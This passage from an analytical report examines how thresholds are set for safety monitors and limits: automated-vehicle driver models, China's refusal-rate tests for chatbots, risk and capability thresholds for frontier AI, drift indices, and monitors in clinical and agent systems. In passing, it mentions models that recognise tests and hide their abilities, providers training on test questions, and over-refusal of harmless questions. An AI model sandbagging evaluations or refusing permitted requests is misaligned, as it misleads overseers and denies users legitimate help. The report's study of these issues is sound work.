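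Later work tends to accept the official values. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses the second model's reaction time and braking limits unchanged in its tests.

### The models on the same traffic

De Gelder and Op den Camp compared four models on the highD traffic. One followed the cut-in rule, and the others were a version of the first model driver, RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model. In each simulation, a model took over one car while the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths. Because the original traffic was so uneventful, they ran each scene ten times, with starting gaps from 2 s down to 0.2 s. These are the shares of simulations that ended in a collision:

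| Model | Car ahead brakes (4,820 runs) | Car cuts in (3,620 runs) | Car ahead leaves the lane (8,190 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 45.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| First model driver | 27.0% | 14.9% | 0.8% |
| RSS | 0.1% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.3% | 10.7% | 0.3% |

In the first column of results, which matters most for following distance, RSS had six crashes and the cut-in rule had 2,202. The two models with the most crashes brake based on time to collision and don't account for the front car's deceleration. When two cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite however small the gap, so these models start braking only after the front car has become noticeably slower. A monitor for following distance therefore shouldn't use time to collision alone.

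The comparison is unfair in one respect. The regulation's cut-in rule covers only cars that cut in and then keep their speed, so its failure when the car ahead brakes is weak evidence about how well it serves its purpose.

The percentages also depend on the artificial starting gaps. At 0.2 s, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 6 m behind the next one, closer than any of the models would normally follow. The table shows only collisions, so a model that braked all the time would do very well. The results are therefore evidence about detection, but not about how often each model would slow down needlessly.

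De Gelder and Op den Camp focused mainly on how to describe the test scenes. When they replaced the front car's recorded braking with a simplified version like the regulation's, many of the failures no longer appeared. They recommend that the regulation require a justification for the simplification. An authority that sets a threshold and tests it on oversimplified scenes could approve a system that crashes in real traffic.

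The developers of the Fuzzy Safety Model had already compared the same four approaches in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They concluded that their own model classified real traffic best, and it became part of the proposal to amend the regulation. They may well have been right that drivers who ease off early avoid emergencies, and the low crash rate in the later study fits this. Still, a regulator should want an independent comparison before it adopts a model.

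Olleja and colleagues ran a more independent check using 38 real near-crashes from recordings of more than 3,000 volunteer drivers in the United States. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had avoided a crash by braking. The team replaced that driver's reaction with the response of each of the regulation's two model drivers.

The first generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. By its standard, those crashes would have been unpreventable, although ordinary drivers had avoided crashing in the same cases. The second usually braked much earlier than the real drivers, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that it reacts too readily to small sideways movements.

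The sample is small, and it includes only events in which the driver avoided the crash, was not distracted and braked instead of steering. This selection makes the human drivers look better than drivers in general. But the regulation's standard is a competent and careful driver, so attentive drivers who avoided a crash are a reasonable comparison.

### The rules in force

Approvals under the original regulation, with its limit of 60 km/h, are still valid. Countries that apply the regulation must accept them until 1 September 2027 if they were first issued before September 2023, and may refuse them after that. Two later proposals in the GlobalAutoRegs archive concern the recording of lane changes and the wording of transitional rules, and do not change the braking values.

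According to IEEE's working group, IEEE 2846-2022 instead defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in safety models such as RSS. One such assumption is how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard leaves their values open, and a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate these values. The working group's page lists a 2025 amendment to IEEE 2846-2022 as approved but awaiting publication.

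The standard also doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, and it leaves out perception errors, which can matter as much as the choice of braking values. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 29 m/s, the RSS distance in the first row of the table is almost 4 m too short.

Leaving the values open lets a manufacturer use different ones for Norway in January and Spain in July, and update them when better data arrive, without waiting for an international amendment. It also gives an auditor a list of questions to ask, and a developer can't satisfy the standard without having considered how hard the front car might brake.

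When manufacturers choose the values themselves, there is no common minimum. Two manufacturers could both consider every assumption on the list, with one choosing 6 and 8 m/s² and the other 4 and 10. On the same road at the same speed, their cars would keep gaps of 43 and 96 m. The manufacturer with the shorter gap would sell the car that feels more natural in traffic, which is a reason to expect values to drift toward shorter gaps.

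The recommended practice can only partly narrow the range, because developers following it validate the values against performance targets that somebody still has to choose. A regulator who doesn't want to set the braking values could at least require manufacturers to publish them for dry, wet and icy roads. Anyone with the formula could then calculate the gap each car is supposed to keep.

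## Limits set by an authority

UN Regulation No. 157 leaves the following distance at high speed to national rules and manufacturers. China's requirements for chatbots and other generative AI services leave much less open and even set a minimum size for the list of banned keywords. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Companies that register a public AI service with the authorities assess it against these requirements and submit a report. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since November 2025.

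### The Chinese requirements

The 2024 document requires a provider to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The provider then draws at least 300 questions at random from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

The first bank covers 17 risks, including ethnic discrimination, promotion of terrorism and incitement to subvert state power. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by having the model refuse every question near a sensitive subject.

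The provider also tests the answers themselves, using at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of about 2,000 or more. The bank covers the 17 risks and 14 others, such as defamation and copyright infringement. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The 2024 document requires this result from each of three checks, one by people, one by keywords and one by a classifier.

Once a service is operating, its provider must also screen what users type and take measures such as suspending the service for a user who enters unlawful or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day.

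| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | Same figures, in an appendix "for reference" | At assessment |
| Questions to answer | At most 5% of 300 or more refused | Same figures, in the same appendix | At assessment |
| Content of answers | At least 90% of 1,000 or more acceptable | 90% in the main text, sample size in the appendix | At assessment |
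| Repeated unlawful input | Act after three in a row or five in a day | Provider chooses the numbers and announces the rule | At run time |

The 2025 standard is therefore formally looser, and a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as recommended. But an assessor who follows the appendix would still mark a model as non-compliant if it refused only 94% of the first sample, so the old figures may still matter just as much. According to the introduction to the English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

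### Assessment limits and run-time limits

If a refusal counts as an alarm, the 95% is a minimum detection rate and the 5% is a maximum false-alarm rate. There may be no threshold that meets both limits. When safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages must be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart for any threshold to meet both. The example monitor would fail because its averages are only 3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of safe tasks would catch only 91% of unsafe ones, and one that catches 95% of unsafe tasks would flag almost 9% of safe ones. The provider would need a score that better separates safe tasks from unsafe ones.

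However, both rates apply to answers to test questions, not live traffic. A chatbot that refuses 5% of harmless questions about ethnicity and history may refuse a much smaller share of questions about cooking. GB/T 45654 requires continuous monitoring of services in operation for malicious input such as injection attacks, but sets no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate.

The suspension rule is a real run-time threshold. Its score is the number of unlawful inputs the service detects from one user, and the 2024 document set the threshold at five a day. The document didn't limit the false-alarm rate of the detector that counts them, which matters much more. Suppose a harmless user sends 40 messages a day and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, independently. The chance of five or more flags in a day is 4.8%, so the service would act against about one such user in 21 every day. If the detector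 wrongly flagged 1%, the service would act against about one in 20,000.

Real flags wouldn't be independent either. A novelist who spends an afternoon on a riot scene could easily trigger five. This is a good reason to let each provider set the count to suit its own detector, as the 2025 standard does. But a provider could then announce a limit of 50 a day and almost never have to suspend anyone.

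### How much 300 questions can show

When a model refuses 95% of 300 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/300), or 1.26 percentage points. The 95% confidence margin is about 2.5 points either way, so the true refusal rate could plausibly be from 92.5% to 97.5%.

To pass, the model has to refuse at least 285 of the 300. The chance of this depends on its true refusal rate as follows:

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
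|---|---|
| 97% | 98% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 92% | 3% |

Most models that are well below the limit fail the test. But a provider that tried ten versions, each with a true rate of 93% and a fresh set of questions, would have about a two in three chance that at least one passed. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the authority would have to require 292 refusals instead of 285.

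All this assumes that the questions are independent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur applies a standard correction for grouped questions, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 300 questions split evenly across the 17 risks, m is about 18. If ρ were 0.1, the sample would be equivalent to about 113 independent questions, and the margin would grow to 4 points.

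An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank of 500 questions has to include only 20 on each risk, so a sample of 300 might contain 12 about promoting terrorism. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would pass with a 96% refusal rate.

For some subjects, 95% is far too low. TC260 tells providers to pay attention to the possible use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons, but sets no separate figure for it. Proposals for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) mainly address such dangers.

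### Thresholds on risk and on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving workable instructions for a biological weapon, that makes extra safety measures necessary once a model has it.

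The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm itself. Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. If developers set capability thresholds separately for cyberattacks and biological weapons, they may unknowingly accept much more risk in one area than in the other. Risk thresholds for both areas can use the same unit, such as expected deaths.

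Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. The limit ties the estimate to a decision, so the company can't just record it. Because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe safety measures, companies can adopt better ones when they become available.

However, nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. A company that has to stay below a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Because general-purpose models have so many uses, someone must decide which harms count against the developer. Someone must also decide how to weigh lives against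 benefits, but Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

An authority that copies a limit from another industry still has to choose which limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability per year ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Capability thresholds have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Developers can test capabilities with much less uncertainty, but a capability may never lead to harm, so a limit that ignores likelihood can be too strict.

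Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which trace the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and uses them to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions. While risk estimates remain poor, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk.

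A risk threshold could also lead to an alarm threshold. Suppose an authority accepts an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year through a service. Analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year, of which 1% would succeed without a monitor. That would be 0.2 attacks a year, so the monitor may miss at most 5% of the attempts. The result depends heavily on the guess about attempts, as the example monitor shows:

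| Attempts per year | Highest acceptable miss rate | Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 1.93 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.36 | 8.8% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 0.87 | 19% |

Intelligence services might consider 7 and 60 equally plausible. The authority would have clearly decided how much harm is acceptable, but the operator still wouldn't know whether to expect false alarms on 3% or 19% of safe tasks.

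### What had been adopted by late 2026

Developers have mostly adopted the capability part of this recommendation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose safety frameworks define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and the company added a new tier of capability levels in April 2026.

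OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. By then the company believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

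Companies' safety frameworks mostly do not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 20% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gave no acceptable probability for such harm and did not explicitly tie the capability thresholds to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described the thresholds in companies' frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

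Many developers instead judge marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they use different baselines, which makes their judgements hard to compare. The choice of baseline can also weaken a limit over time. If the baseline is always the latest model on the market and each release is allowed to add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten releases could add five points without any company breaking its rule.

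Regulators have relied more on the computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure but an even cruder proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits suitable only as a first filter to identify models that need closer attention.

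California's SB 53 is closer to a risk threshold, although developers choose the threshold values themselves. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the law requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, which then trigger mitigation and disclosure.

Developers also decide for themselves what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of model development and says the company held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions, which makes a specific body accountable for them, though that body is within the organisation.

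### Checking whether a system meets the limit

An authority that sets a limit on harm has to know what test result would show that a system meets it. By the cost rule, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1 to L after the test. Since the test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, that ratio must be at most

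1/(L × prior odds).

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the limit is 1/100. Kaur then supposes that an unsafe model does harm in a share p of trials and an acceptable one in half that share. If n independent trials produce no harm at all, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

Setting this equal to 1/100 and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient test:

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Trials needed, all without harm |
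|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough for only the first row. TC260's refusal test has 300 questions and allows 15 failures. It can detect a model that often gives unacceptable answers, but the authority can learn almost nothing from it about harms as rare as one in 1,000.

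These numbers depend only moderately on the assumptions. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, an authority that started 90% sure the model was safe would need about 4,800 trials, and one that started 90% sure it was unsafe would need about 13,600. If an acceptable model did harm a tenth as often as an unsafe one, instead of half as often, an authority that started with even odds would need only about 5,100. The test could continue after a single harmful answer, but the requirement would rise from 9,204 to about 10,590 trials.

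Test questions also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, which weakens the comparison, because the danger comes mainly from attackers, whose prompts may look more like the tests. Still, without some evidence that test questions resemble real use, a clean test result supports a limit on harm only for the kinds of questions tested.

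More informative tests can help more than additional tests. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to acceptable) of 1/9, and three independent failures bring it below 1/100. The authority has to know both success rates to calculate this. To estimate the first, Kaur suggests trying the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Failed attacks would still look more reassuring than they are if the model being tested recognised the test and hid its abilities.

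A capability threshold is easier to enforce when uncertainty counts against the developer. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra before it had established that the model was at the Critical level. Under such a rule, a weak test leads to more precautions instead of false assurance. The rule may also delay a harmless model, a drawback the authority should acknowledge when it makes the rule.

Risk estimates are harder to check because they can rest on judgement instead of trials. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies have separate assessors estimate each step towards a disaster, such as acquiring and then releasing a biological weapon. No single assessor could then easily steer the total towards a convenient answer. But errors multiply, so if five assessors each gave half the true probability of their step, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

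Limits on false alarms are the easiest to verify because an authority can collect as many harmless questions as it needs. Under the rule that Gao used, 59 such questions without a refusal are enough to confirm a 5% limit.

### The case for authority

When an official limit turns out to be wrong, people know whom to ask about it. The Chinese rules also make specific people responsible for the assessment. If a provider assesses its own service, TC260 requires signatures from its legal representative and the people in charge of safety and legal compliance. Having to sign gives these three senior people a reason to read the results, though it doesn't improve the test itself.

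Common limits also make companies easier to compare. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify when a model has crossed one. They propose shared thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, based on expected harm. Without a common minimum, competition may lead companies to loosen their limits.

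Finally, a published number shows what the authority values. China's 5% limit on refusing harmless questions protects users who would otherwise have little say. A company that gets the blame for harmful answers but not for needless refusals has every reason to set its alarm threshold too low. People who think 5% is too high, or that the list of things to refuse includes legitimate political speech, at least know what they are objecting to. (Many people outside China would object to the list much more than to the percentages.)

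### The case against, and some replies

Fixed limits go out of date quickly in this field. China set limits of three and five unlawful inputs, and the successor standard dropped them in less than two years. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

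An authority can define the limit relative to the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This keeps the list of covered systems current, but the paper acknowledges that if progress slowed, very few systems might be covered, even if the existing ones were dangerous. Anterola and colleagues likewise base their threshold for automated AI research on the observed rate of progress. A moving limit would be less suitable for harms such as deaths, which don't become more acceptable when every company's models improve.

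Risk thresholds should need revision less often than the other kinds. An acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack doesn't depend on which model is newest, but the capability and alarm thresholds that engineers derive from it do. An authority could therefore fix the acceptable risk for years and require companies to recalculate the derived thresholds after each major update.

The more serious objection is that companies may aim to pass the test instead of making the system safe. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds are sharp, and a useful threshold is a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. If the threshold is a 95% refusal rate on the test questions, a provider whose model scores 94% has a strong incentive to gain one more point, while one at 96% has hardly any incentive to reach 99%.

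A provider could gain that point most easily by training on the test questions. GB/T 45654 suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It describes a separate bank for the official assessment, but doesn't require the two banks to contain different questions. A model could learn to refuse those questions and still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test questions secret. This would cost little compared with training a model, and an authority that is serious about its limit should require it.

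Rigid rules can also block better safety measures. The 2024 document addresses this by letting a provider use a different measure if it explains the measure in detail and proves that it is equally effective. This places the burden of proof on the provider, which knows most about its own system.

Even an honest operator can mistake the official limit for the best value. For the robots in *RESCUE*, an official budget of 5% would have permitted a monitor that did more harm than good, so the operator would still have had to assess the harm from its own alarms.

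## Thresholds written down before there were data

An operator who has no record of past cases, no posterior and no official limit must still choose a threshold before switching a monitor on. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) show that a threshold that looks sensible can perform badly. Their testbed raises an alarm when a person trusts a chatbot much more, or much less, than its work deserves.

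Fifteen people used the chatbot, five each for legal, financial and hiring tasks. At every step, the testbed estimated the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each as a number between 0 and 1. It based the trust estimate mainly on whether the person accepted the chatbot's responses, and the trustworthiness estimate on the notes of an observer who secretly introduced flaws and corrections. The monitor's score was the gap between the two numbers.

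Ding and colleagues set the thresholds through piloting. They gave the legal tasks the lowest one because they considered the stakes highest there. The software didn't reliably record which threshold was in force, so they later recalculated the alarms from the logged scores:

| Task | Threshold | Steps in alarm | Share | Share with a threshold of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.06 | 32 of 50 | 64% | 54% |
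| Financial | 0.07 | 37 of 45 | 82% | 78% |
| Hiring | 0.08 | 34 of 49 | 69% | 69% |

The monitor was in alarm on 103 of 144 steps. The median gap was 0.148, almost twice the highest threshold. Reducing the alarms to half of all steps would have required a threshold of about 0.15. The legal tasks, which were supposed to have the most sensitive monitor, had the fewest alarms.

### Why the riskiest task had the fewest alarms

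How often a monitor raises an alarm depends on its threshold and on the scores it is applied to. The gaps were smaller in the legal tasks than in the others, and lowering the threshold from 0.08 to 0.06 added only five alarms in 50 steps. The legal monitor would have needed a threshold below 0.04 to raise alarms more often than the financial one. This couldn't have been predicted from a ranking of tasks by stakes, which doesn't measure the size of the gaps.

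Some of the gaps came from how the testbed calculated its numbers. The chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Participants' trust started between 0.540 and 0.746, based on a questionnaire. This gap put every session in alarm before anyone had typed a word, which accounts for at least 15 of the 103 alarms.

Timing also created gaps, because the testbed lowered the chatbot's number as soon as the observer noted a flaw but updated the person's number only after they had read and rated the response. In one legal session, a flaw widened the gap to 0.384, partly because of this delay, and the gap shrank to 0.158 at the next step, when the participant reacted.

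Fewer alarms in the legal tasks would be the right result if those participants judged the chatbot better. Nobody can tell whether they did, because the two numbers come from different kinds of evidence and a gap of 0.1 has no fixed meaning. Ding and colleagues suggest testing people on choices between options of independently known quality, so that a bad choice is clearly the person's mistake. With that reference, an operator could set a false-alarm budget for each task according to the stakes and work out the thresholds from the scores.

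They also propose adjusting the alarm threshold to the gaps observed in each task, or to the uncertainty of the two estimates. The first option would prevent a monitor from sounding on 72% of steps. But a rule that flags the largest tenth of gaps would flag only a tenth even if every user trusted the chatbot far too much.

### Two levels borrowed from credit scoring

Drift monitors often use numbers with a longer history and not much more support. The population stability index (PSI) compares an old sample of scores with a new one. The operator divides the scores into bins and calculates

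PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

with one term for each bin. A bin that grows from 10% to 15% of the scores adds 0.02. By custom, a PSI above 0.1 means a moderate change and one above 0.25 means a large change that requires action.

The custom comes from lenders, who use the index to check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a scoring model. Writers on the subject usually trace the levels to *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, Edward Lewis's textbook from the early 1990s. The levels are rules of thumb, and Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who worked out the statistical properties of the index in 2020, noted that people use them without reference to error rates.

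Those error rates depend heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, the shares in the bins still differ by chance. For two samples of n scores each and ten equal bins, the PSI is then approximately 2/n times a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom. That variable averages 9, so the PSI averages 0.18 for samples of 100 and 0.018 for samples of 1,000. The same approximation gives the share of comparisons that exceed each level when there is no drift at all:

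| Scores in each sample | PSI above 0.1 | PSI above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.3% | almost never |
| 1,000 | one in ten million | almost never |

An operator who used ten bins to compare 100 new scores a week with 100 old ones would have about ten false alarms a year at the higher threshold, 0.25. With 20 bins, more than 80% of the comparisons would exceed 0.25. For a false-alarm rate of 5% with ten bins, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.34 for samples of 100 and 0.034 for samples of 1,000.

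A fixed PSI level has some merit when samples are large. With a million scores, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag changes too small to matter, whereas a PSI of 0.25 corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. But whether such a shift is tolerable depends on the monitor. In the example monitor with a threshold of 2, it would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 6.7%. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms would want to know long before the PSI reached 0.25.

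### A default that depends on a guess

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents with different owners write the rules for their shared work and humans settle disputes. One of the system's default alarms sounds when an approval rate exceeds 95%. A rate that high can mean that nobody is really checking or that there is little to object to.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that the alert rate is 3.9% if the normal approval rate is 85%, as they assume, but 24.4% if it is 95%. A system that deserved more approvals would therefore have about six times as many alerts. They ask for the value to be calibrated on data from companion experiments. Because they published the calculation along with the default, readers can see that the normal approval rate is unknown and roughly how much harm a wrong guess would do.

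### A full table without data

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, go further and publish a complete schedule of interventions against AI systems that threaten democracy. They give each incident a severity score between 0 and 1. An intervention starts when a large enough share of past incidents reaches a given severity, and both numbers change over a six-year introduction:

| Intervention | Severity, start to end | Required share of incidents, start to end |
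|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | 0.2 to 0.3 | 10% to 15% |
| Regulatory review | 0.5 to 0.6 | 5% to 10% |
| Emergency response | 0.8 to 0.75 | 1% to 5% |

A formula moves each value smoothly from start to end. After one year, it would put the severity level for an emergency response at 0.796, although no measurement supports three decimal places of precision.

Two of the three severity levels in the table rise as institutions mature, although Sahoo and Chhawacharia write that the levels fall and the thresholds become more sensitive. The required share of incidents also rises in every row, and both changes make an intervention harder to trigger. In a record of 200 incidents, two severe ones would be enough for an emergency response at the start, but ten would be needed at the end. One catastrophic incident would not be enough in either case.

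A later appendix has different rules, under which a safety committee can demand changes to an AI system that scores above 0.6 and temporarily suspend one that scores above 0.8. It's unclear what should happen to a system that scores 0.78 once the emergency level has fallen to 0.75.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to calibrate the thresholds on past cases, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal and failures of content moderation during the 2020 elections. Because the cases they name are all known failures or abuses, calibrating on them could show whether the thresholds would have caught those cases, but not how often they would trigger an intervention without good reason. Sahoo and Chhawacharia answer the conference checklist's question about statistical significance by saying that the paper "does not need any statistical validations". Its table of probabilities does need them, though its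 proposal for citizen panels may not.

They do intend a high score to start a deliberation instead of an automatic penalty, and they want the thresholds reviewed every year. But someone may copy the table without the surrounding text. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which describes how to validate AI agents, guards against this by labelling its thresholds as example values with no evidence behind them. One is a limit of 2% on unsafe actions. In the paper's industrial example, two of 25 recommendations (8%) were unsafe. Even if the recommendations were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. A single unsafe recommendation out of 25 would have exceeded the limit. The paper therefore recommends using such a rate to prompt a review, and immediately blocking any action that breaks a hard safety rule.

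### Leaving the value open

Eide and Holt (2026) propose no threshold values in *ARC-2*, because they have no operating data to base them on. They leave the values to each deployment and invite people who run robots to contribute some. Their scheme compares each robot's behaviour with the behaviour its certificate covers. Larger departures lead to tighter restrictions, and collisions or excessive force trigger a protective response immediately. The document that authorises a robot must record how its operator set the thresholds, when they may change, and what evidence a change requires.

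This avoids false precision, but every operator then has to do the calibration. Eide and Holt want operators to calibrate one of the alarms by its average run length, the average number of checks between false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks a robot every hour and will accept one false alarm a month, or one in 720 checks. By the rule Gao used, confirming that rate at 95% confidence takes about 2,160 independent checks without an alarm, or three months of hourly checks. Hourly checks on the same robot are unlikely to be independent, so confirmation would probably take longer, and a small clinic with one robot may never achieve it.

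Under a provisional rule for operators without such data, the alarm sounds when at least two of three signs are present: a large departure from certified behaviour, a fast one, or departures in several subsystems at once. Someone still has to set thresholds for what counts as large, fast or a departure. If each sign appeared in 5% of safe checks, independently of the others, the rule would have a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, compared with 5% if the signs always appeared together.

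An open value is also easy to abuse. A manufacturer can set a number so high that the alarm never sounds and still claim to follow the scheme. The duty to document the choice helps only if someone with the power to reject it reads the document. For a related decision, Eide and Holt let restrictions on a robot take effect automatically but require a human review before widening what it may do. A similar rule would suit thresholds. An operator could make an alarm more sensitive at will but would need approval to make it less sensitive.

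### Approving a range and a procedure

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the actions an AI assistant proposes in a hospital, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. When the system has to interpret free text, it requires a minimum confidence and otherwise sends the proposal back or passes it to a person. Wu and colleagues call 0.9 a conservative starting default for this minimum. Hospitals may tune it for each type of task and unit within a declared range, and the software rejects values outside that range.

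Some rules are fixed. Every action that changes something must pass the checks, and an unresolved uncertainty can never lead to approval. To change a threshold, a hospital reruns stored cases to see which actions the new value would newly allow or block, and reviews the result. This is far better than an engineer changing the number without review, and it leaves a history an auditor can follow.

Setting a threshold before there are data works best when the number means the same thing everywhere. ClinGuard can also use a patient's blood pressure, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, which describes the same condition in every ward. But a confidence of 0.9 from a language model may mean something different for each model and each kind of note, so a range that suited one model might be wrong for its replacement.

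Whoever approves a range of thresholds must accept the worst results within it. If an authority allowed thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5 for the example monitor, it would accept false-alarm rates of up to 6.7% and detection rates as low as 69%. A wide enough range does not constrain the threshold at all, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to choose the high end, where the monitor causes fewer interruptions.

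The procedure for changing thresholds can also move them in the wrong direction. In ClinGuard, when staff override too many alarms, the hospital reconsiders the threshold. Many overrides may mean that the alarms are false, but tired staff may also be dismissing real ones. If the hospital loosens the threshold each time, it rewards staff for ignoring alarms. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by also tracking near misses and having clinicians review each change, although the reviews take up the time of the people the system was supposed to relieve.

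No hospital has tested any of this in live use. In bench tests, Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of fault into proposals, and ClinGuard caught 91% of 1,000 faulty versions based on synthetic patient records and 87% of 500 based on real ones. They derived the faults from ClinGuard's own checks, so these rates probably overstate its performance. No proposal gained approval in the tests, partly because the records lacked required documents. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often the system would stop a sound proposal, which a hospital would need to know to choose between 0.8 and 0.9.

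### Running silently first

A hospital could find out by running the monitor for a while without acting on its alarms. Wu and colleagues plan to do this in a trial at Duke Health. In each hospital unit, the system will at first only draft actions while the team calibrates its checks and measures normal delays. It will then propose real actions, with a person approving each one that affects anyone outside.

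An operator can use the logged scores to try any number of thresholds afterwards. Ding and colleagues did this for their testbed. If they had done it before choosing thresholds of 0.06 to 0.08, they would have seen that those values put the monitor in alarm most of the time. However, replaying a log can't account for how real alarms change what people do next.

A silent run can also replace a guess about what is normal. ClinGuard has an alarm for suspicious approval patterns, much like AgentCity's, but it measures each unit's normal pattern during the silent run instead of assuming a normal approval rate of 85%. The alarm sounds when a unit later departs from its own pattern, or when its approval rate reaches 100% without a recent change in policy. However, if checks were already too lax during the silent run, the alarm treats that as normal and may sound when someone tightens them.

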